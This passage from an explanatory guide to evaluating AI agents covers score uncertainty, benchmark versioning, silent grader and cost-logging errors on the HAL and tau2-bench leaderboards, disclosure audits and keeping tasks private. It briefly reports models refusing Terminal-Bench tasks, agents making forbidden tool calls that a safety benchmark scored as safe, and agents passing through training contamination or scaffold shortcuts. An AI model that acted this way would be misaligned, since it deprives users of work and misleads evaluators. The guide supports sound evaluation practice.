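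Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was worded differently. Five trials with identical wording would not reveal this, so if the shop's customers word the same complaint in different ways, its trials should too. On tau-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

How consistent an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but is unacceptable if it works alone. Their results page, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, recommends minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before deployment.

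### Reporting the result

A margin such as "± 2" is ambiguous because it could be a standard deviation between runs, a standard error or a 95% interval, and it may or may not include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran every task three times, published standard errors and marked as joint best any result within one standard error of the highest. This is much better than printing only the top score in bold. But two equally good agents with independent errors of the same size would differ by more than one standard error almost half the time, so an agent outside the margin isn't necessarily worse.

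The shop's report could say:

> The current agent passed 54.5% of trials on 100 tasks, with five trials per task. The standard error of that pass rate is 1.5 points as an estimate for these tasks and 4.0 points as an estimate for similar tasks. The agent passed all five trials on 32% of the tasks. The rival agent scored 6.0 points higher on the same tasks, with a 95% interval, paired by task, of 1.7 to 10.3 points.

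The usual formulas are unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If an agent passes the refund task in all 20 trials, they give a standard error of zero, although the agent may well fail in a later trial. An agent that fails 14% of the time would still pass all 20 trials about 5% of the time, so the shop can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. To claim with the same confidence that the agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, the shop would need 299 trials without a failure.

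## Versioning, re-grading and publishing the evaluation

Suppose the shop has published its agent's score on the 100 tasks, and a developer then notices that the refund grader rejects a correct refunds.csv if the file doesn't end with a line break. The instruction doesn't include this requirement, so the grader is wrong. Agents will keep failing for correct work unless the shop fixes the grader, but after the fix, next month's score will come from a slightly different test.

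Most benchmarks eventually need corrections, because some faults appear only with use. A Terminal-Bench reviewer, writing for Snorkel AI, found further faults by running reference solutions in parallel and back to back. Faults also waste money. In the Terminal-Bench tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, 28.8% of the tokens in failed trials had been spent on work that proved solvable in the corrected version.

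Even a sound task stops being useful for comparing the leading agents once they all pass it every time. A task also becomes less useful when its answer leaks. In December 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) withdrew one scaffold's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* page because the scaffold's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that if nobody tracks changes to an evaluation, people may credit a model with an improvement that came from those changes.

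### Rerun, re-grade or reuse

Software developers number their releases so that users know whether an update will break their programs. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, uses the same kind of number, x.y.z, to tell evaluators what to do with the trials they already have:

- If x goes up, rerun the agent. Something it sees or uses has changed, such as the instruction, the data, the tools, or the time and memory available.
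- If y goes up, re-grade the stored trials. Only the grader has changed.
- If z goes up, reuse the old scores. The change affects only things like documentation, an unreliable reference solution or the pinning of a dependency.

The team's earlier scheme, in Terminal-Bench's *Versioning*, had the same three numbers but didn't connect them to old trials.

Each task has its own version, and the largest change to any task determines how the benchmark's version number changes. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes software that compares the old and new versions and reruns or re-grades only the tasks that need it. If the shop changed the tools in one of its 100 tasks, it would need to run five new trials of that task but could keep the other 495 trials.

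AISI's Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 evaluations, has a simpler scheme. According to its *Task Versioning*, the number in a version such as 3-A goes up when results may no longer be comparable, and the letter advances when the way of starting the evaluation changes. This is enough to prevent a bad comparison, but it doesn't show whether existing runs could be re-graded instead of repeated, which matters when a full run costs thousands of dollars.

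Evaluators can re-grade a run only if they saved everything the new grader needs. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has run the grader in a separate container. It copies files such as database snapshots, trained models and engineering drawings from the agent's container to the grader's, and saves them.

The "reuse" category needs some caution because pinning a dependency can make correct work fail, as with setuptools in the Astropy image, even though it is supposed to leave scores unchanged. Rerunning the reference solution and a few trials would be sensible before assuming that a change is harmless.

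### What Terminal-Bench 4.0 changed

The release removed eight of the 74 tasks. Two were too easy, meaning that every model in the latest generation had solved them in all five trials. Models refused to attempt two others, two had solutions in public, and two had quality or compatibility problems that the team couldn't resolve. Terminal-Bench also fixed instructions, environments or graders in 19 tasks. (The Terminal-Bench page on Snorkel AI's site counts 20.)

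Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. This change requires new trials because Terminal-Bench shows agents their time limit, so a longer one might change an agent's plan even on a task it would have finished early. If the team had only removed tasks, evaluators could have dropped the old trials of those tasks and averaged the rest.

A rerun on this scale is expensive. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, and Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A score of 30% on version 4.0 also means something different from 30% on version 3.0, because removing tasks that every model passes lowers every score, while removing tasks that models refuse raises them.

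### Three changes to the refund task

Suppose the refund task starts at version 1.0.0 and the shop makes these changes in turn:

| Change | New version | Old trials |
|---|---|---|
| A developer rewrites the notes that explain to colleagues what the task tests | 1.0.1 | Reuse |
| The grader accepts refunds.csv with or without a final line break | 1.1.0 | Re-grade |
| The instruction adds, "If the refund tool gives no reply, check the order before trying again" | 2.0.0 | Rerun |

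In the last case, the old scores aren't comparable with new ones, even though the pass condition stays the same. The new sentence would probably prevent some double refunds, so agents that never saw it took a harder test.

To re-grade the runs with the changed grader, the shop needs the exact refunds.csv that each agent left behind. If the harness saved only the tool calls, someone would have to repeat them to rebuild the file, and any mistake could change the score.

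### Four silent errors on two leaderboards

A version number shows which grader the evaluator meant to use, but that grader may not have run, or may have run on the wrong data. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, November 2026) reports an audit of HAL and the tau2-bench leaderboard. Liu used only published files, without running an agent or calling a model, and found four errors that had all produced believable numbers.

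The first error was in HAL's cost column. When a scaffold calls a model through a wrapper library, the log can contain two nested entries for the same call, with identical responses and token counts. HAL added up every entry, which exactly doubled the cost in 70 of the 134 runs with logs. The cost was correct in 46 runs. Because the error varied with the scaffold and the provider, it also distorted cost comparisons between agents.

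For example, HAL listed the cost of a Claude Opus 4.1 run as $149.98, twice the correct figure of $74.99 by this method. The *TAU-bench Airline* page marks that row, like all the others, as a result the HAL team had reproduced. Reproducing the run with the same accounting code would have repeated the double count.

The next error concerned a scaffold whose trials often went ungraded. HAL had run nine models both in a scaffold built for tau-bench and in its own general-purpose one. The general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower on the 41 airline tasks that touch the database, but this gap can't be attributed simply to its lack of specialisation. tau-bench calculates a result only when the conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and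 exited before either happened, so the grader never ran and HAL stored the trial as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of the specialised scaffold's trials but only 51% of the general-purpose one's.

Liu replayed the agents' actions and applied the benchmark's rule to the ungraded trials. The general-purpose scaffold's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, which tied it with the other scaffold. Most of the gain came from tasks where the database should end up unchanged, as it would if the agent did nothing. Both scaffolds get this easy credit, so the comparison is fair, but tasks that require a change are better evidence of work that the original grading missed. On those tasks, the pass rate rose from 28% to 33%, because the agent had made the required change in 23 ungraded trials and received no credit.

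HAL's stored records also contained actions the agents never took. tau-bench's grader works out the correct end state by carrying out the reference actions in the environment the agent used, which adds them to the list of the agent's actions. HAL saved the whole list as the agent's. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. Anyone who used these records to study agents or train a model would partly have been using the grader's behaviour.

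The extra actions usually come at the end, but not always. In the first analysis, in September, Liu looked for them only at the end and missed 73 trials. The November version corrects this.

### How re-grading itself went wrong

The remaining error arose in tau2-bench, which lets evaluators re-grade stored trials with new code. Liu tried this on three sets of tasks.

A justified correction can change a ranking. In banking, the maintainers had announced the new grader and warned that scores would not be comparable. The new grader did not turn any passes into failures, but Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth, and 4 of the 136 pairs of agents changed order.

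An update changed the pass conditions of 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the changes but included no warning that older and newer scores might not be comparable. Re-grading 800 older trials changed 77 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Score changes ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

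In telecom, the new scores were wrong. Tau2-bench has a mode in which the agent works without a simulated customer, and the re-grading command detected this mode by checking for one agent name. Four files used a slightly different name, so the command rebuilt their environments without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools returned "not found". The command issued a warning for each call but still printed a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which is good evidence that the name check caused the drops.

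This failure was possible because tau2-bench rebuilds the end state from a list of actions. Storing the end state itself, as Terminal-Bench does, takes more space but has fewer ways to fail. For the refund task, the final database and the /shop folder are small enough to keep for every trial.

### What would have exposed the errors

Liu proposes checks that mostly use numbers the software already has:

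1. Report the share of trials that the grader scored, and list the rest separately. A reader who saw "30% passed, 51% graded" would have known not to trust the comparison.
2. Calculate costs from the outermost log entry for each call, and print the ratio between the total of all entries and this total. A ratio of exactly 2 suggests a double count.
3. Label each recorded action with whoever took it, whether agent, simulated user or grader. The grader should also carry out its reference actions in a separate environment.
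4. Give the grader's version with every score. After re-grading, publish every verdict that changed, and stop the process if too many repeated tool calls return something different from the original.
5. Put a list of known errors inside the archive of trials, where people who download it will find it.

The handling of the corrections shows why the last of these matters. Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October the maintainers replied that they had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. In the notes, they explain that the costs are too high by varying amounts, mark the general-purpose scaffold's scores as lower bounds, and tell users to remove the reference actions. They responded quickly and openly, but as of 3 November they had not changed the scores, costs or files themselves, and someone who had already downloaded them would not see the notes.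 The maintainers of tau-bench and tau2-bench had not yet replied, although an outside contributor had proposed a fix for the telecom error.

Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. Liu expects many more, because any interactive benchmark needs a rule for when a trial has ended, and a call can be counted twice in any layered log. That seems reasonable, especially as HAL's team is more careful than most. None of the errors changes which generation of models is stronger, but they matter for the finer comparisons that leaderboards like HAL exist to support, such as between two scaffolds or between cost and accuracy.

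### What published evaluations leave out

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. An afternoon of reading didn't settle which one to cite. The paper audits eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, such as question-answering tests. It scores each benchmark's original paper and code repository together, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five subjects: the benchmark's version and tasks, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures.

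The eight agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. AgentBench scored highest of the agent papers at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA each scored 0.20. None of the eight reported what the evaluation cost to run or identified its environment by digest.

One auditor assigned all the marks in a single pass, and according to the paper, a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of them. Changing three marks by half a point each would move the agent average by less than 0.04, so the gap would remain. Leaving out the scaffold mark, which applies only to agents, lowers their average slightly, to 0.36, contrary to the paper's suggestion that this mark pulls the average down. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation, because all twelve introduced well-known benchmarks, and later papers that report new agents' scores may disclose either more or less than these do.

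In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) inspected 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped trials beside the main score. They also rescored stored outputs under different rules. On SWE-bench Verified, two scaffolds with the same GPT-4o model were 15.6 points apart when a missing fix counted as a failure, and 13.3 points apart when those tasks were excluded. On tau-bench, changing the grader moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

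Their largest difference, 20.9 points, came from MLE-bench, where agents enter past machine-learning competitions. The same entries scored 34.2% when a pass meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. Because these conditions measure different levels of achievement, the gap is more a reason to state the pass condition next to the score than a sign of unreliable scoring.

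### A card for the scaffold

For the scaffold, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose a standard "Harness Card". It has seven parts:

- execution, including the step and time limits and network access
- tools and the form of their error messages
- context, meaning how much history the model reads and how the scaffold shortens it
- scheduling, which covers retries and the rule for stopping
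- observability, or what the scaffold logs
- verification, such as checks on the agent's output
- governance, which covers permissions and human approval

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. The same model's score varied by 8.5 to 13 points across scaffolds, while scores within one scaffold varied by only 2.5 to 5 points across models. They had chosen models with similar scores and included one deliberately minimal scaffold, so the experiment doesn't establish that scaffolds matter more than models in general. They also report that pairs of models changed order in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Three of those six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one trial in 200.

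An unreported difference of 8 points is enough to mislead a reader, so the case for disclosure doesn't need the stronger claim. The card does have a practical limit, because their short example fits in seven lines but their full specification for repeating the experiment runs to more than 20. Although a card helps readers notice that two scaffolds differ, they need the code to run either one again.

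### Public tasks or private ones

When evaluators publish everything, outsiders can help find and fix errors. Z.ai's work contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026), and Liu needed published records to find the leaderboard errors. Researchers can also use stored transcripts to study questions that nobody asked during the original evaluation. Masters and colleagues re-examined 4,855 responses that a safety benchmark had scored as safe based on the agent's text, and found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 of them (20.6%).

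But publishing a benchmark makes it easier for agents to pass without the skills it is meant to test. Companies may train models on the tasks, either deliberately or by collecting them with the rest of the web. Developers can also adjust a scaffold until it suits the known tasks. *AI Agents That Matter* warns that agents developed this way take shortcuts and are fragile. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks where possible.

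If the tasks are private, readers cannot check their quality. Nearly a third of Terminal-Bench 2.0's tasks had faults even though anyone could inspect them, and there is no obvious reason why a private set would have fewer. Most evaluators will want a compromise between publishing their tasks and keeping them private.

**Held-out tasks with a public sample.** The shop could publish 20 of its 100 tasks, chosen at random, and keep the other 80 private. Outsiders can then see what the tasks are like and test the graders. If agents later do much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, the public ones have probably leaked. But with the shop's figures and five trials per task, the difference between the two sets has a standard error of about 10 points, so only a gap of around 20 would stand out. A more informative check is whether the gap is wider for models released after the tasks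 became public.

Developers can send their agents to a trusted evaluator who holds the private tasks, as XLANG Lab offers for OSWorld, or an auditor can inspect the tasks under an agreement. Neither arrangement keeps the tasks entirely secret if the model is hosted, because its provider receives every instruction. The evaluator therefore needs terms that prohibit the provider from training on the tasks.

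The shop can publish tasks once it has replaced them. When it first reports a score, it should publish a digest of the private files so that readers can later confirm that the released tasks are the ones the agents attempted.

**Limited release of transcripts.** HAL encrypts its transcripts but publishes a script that decrypts them. This presumably keeps the plain text out of bulk web collections while letting anyone willing to run the script read it, though it relies on good faith. The evaluator may have to remove or restrict parts of records that contain customers' details. Masters and colleagues propose a rollout card that lists what is missing and why, and specifies whether the release is complete, redacted, available on request or only a description.

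The shop's best option seems to be publishing a sample of its tasks first and the rest later. The tasks come from real complaints, so the shop should replace the customers' details before publishing any of them.

### A reporting checklist

In the audit reported in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, every score of zero was for missing information rather than a false statement. The paper concludes that the evaluation harness should write the record automatically at the end of each run, and it provides a template. Automatic recording is more reliable than asking someone to remember the settings months later.

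Common records would also make shared collections of scores more useful. InfoQ (2026) describes one, Hugging Face's Community Evals, which lets other people use existing results in their dashboards and leaderboards. Scores gathered this way are comparable only if each is reported with the conditions under which it was produced.

A report should begin with the claim it supports, as OpenAI recommends. The invented example below describes the shop's benchmark at version 1.1.0, after the correction to the grader.

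| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often the current agent completes refund work in the shop's own system. This is not an estimate of the most the model could do. |
| Benchmark | Shop Refunds 1.1.0, all 100 tasks. 20 are public and 80 private, with a published digest of the private files. |
| Pass condition | All or nothing, checked from the end state |
| Model | Dated version of 12 October 2026, called directly from its maker, reasoning set to high, default temperature. Run on 1–3 December 2026. |
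| Scaffold | Version 3.4, with code, system prompt and tool descriptions published. Four tools, at most 40 steps, no memory between trials. |
| Environment | Image identified by digest, network closed, date fixed at 20 May. 2 GB of memory guaranteed, 6 GB limit, 30 minutes per trial. |
| Grader | Program, version 1.1.0. Accepted the reference solution in 50 of 50 attempts and rejected every bad refund and the do-nothing agent. |
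| Trials | 500 planned, five per task. Six stopped because the host failed, and the shop reran them under its published rule. The grader scored all 500 final trials. |
| Result | 273 of 500 passed (54.6%). Standard error 1.5 points for these tasks and 4.0 for similar tasks. All five trials passed on 32 tasks. |
| Rule violations | Three passes disqualified and counted as failures. Without this, the score would be 55.2%. |
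| Failures | 96 wrong item or amount, 71 missing or incorrect log entry, 45 out of steps or time, 12 unwanted changes, 3 disqualified |
| Cost | 41 million input tokens and 2.1 million output tokens, counting each call once. $81.90 in total, or $0.30 per solved task. |
| Changes since the last version | The grader now accepts a file without a final line break. Re-grading turned four failures into passes and no passes into failures, raising the score from 53.8%. |
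| Stored files | Transcripts, end states and grader output for the public tasks, with a list of known errors. Auditors can request the rest. |
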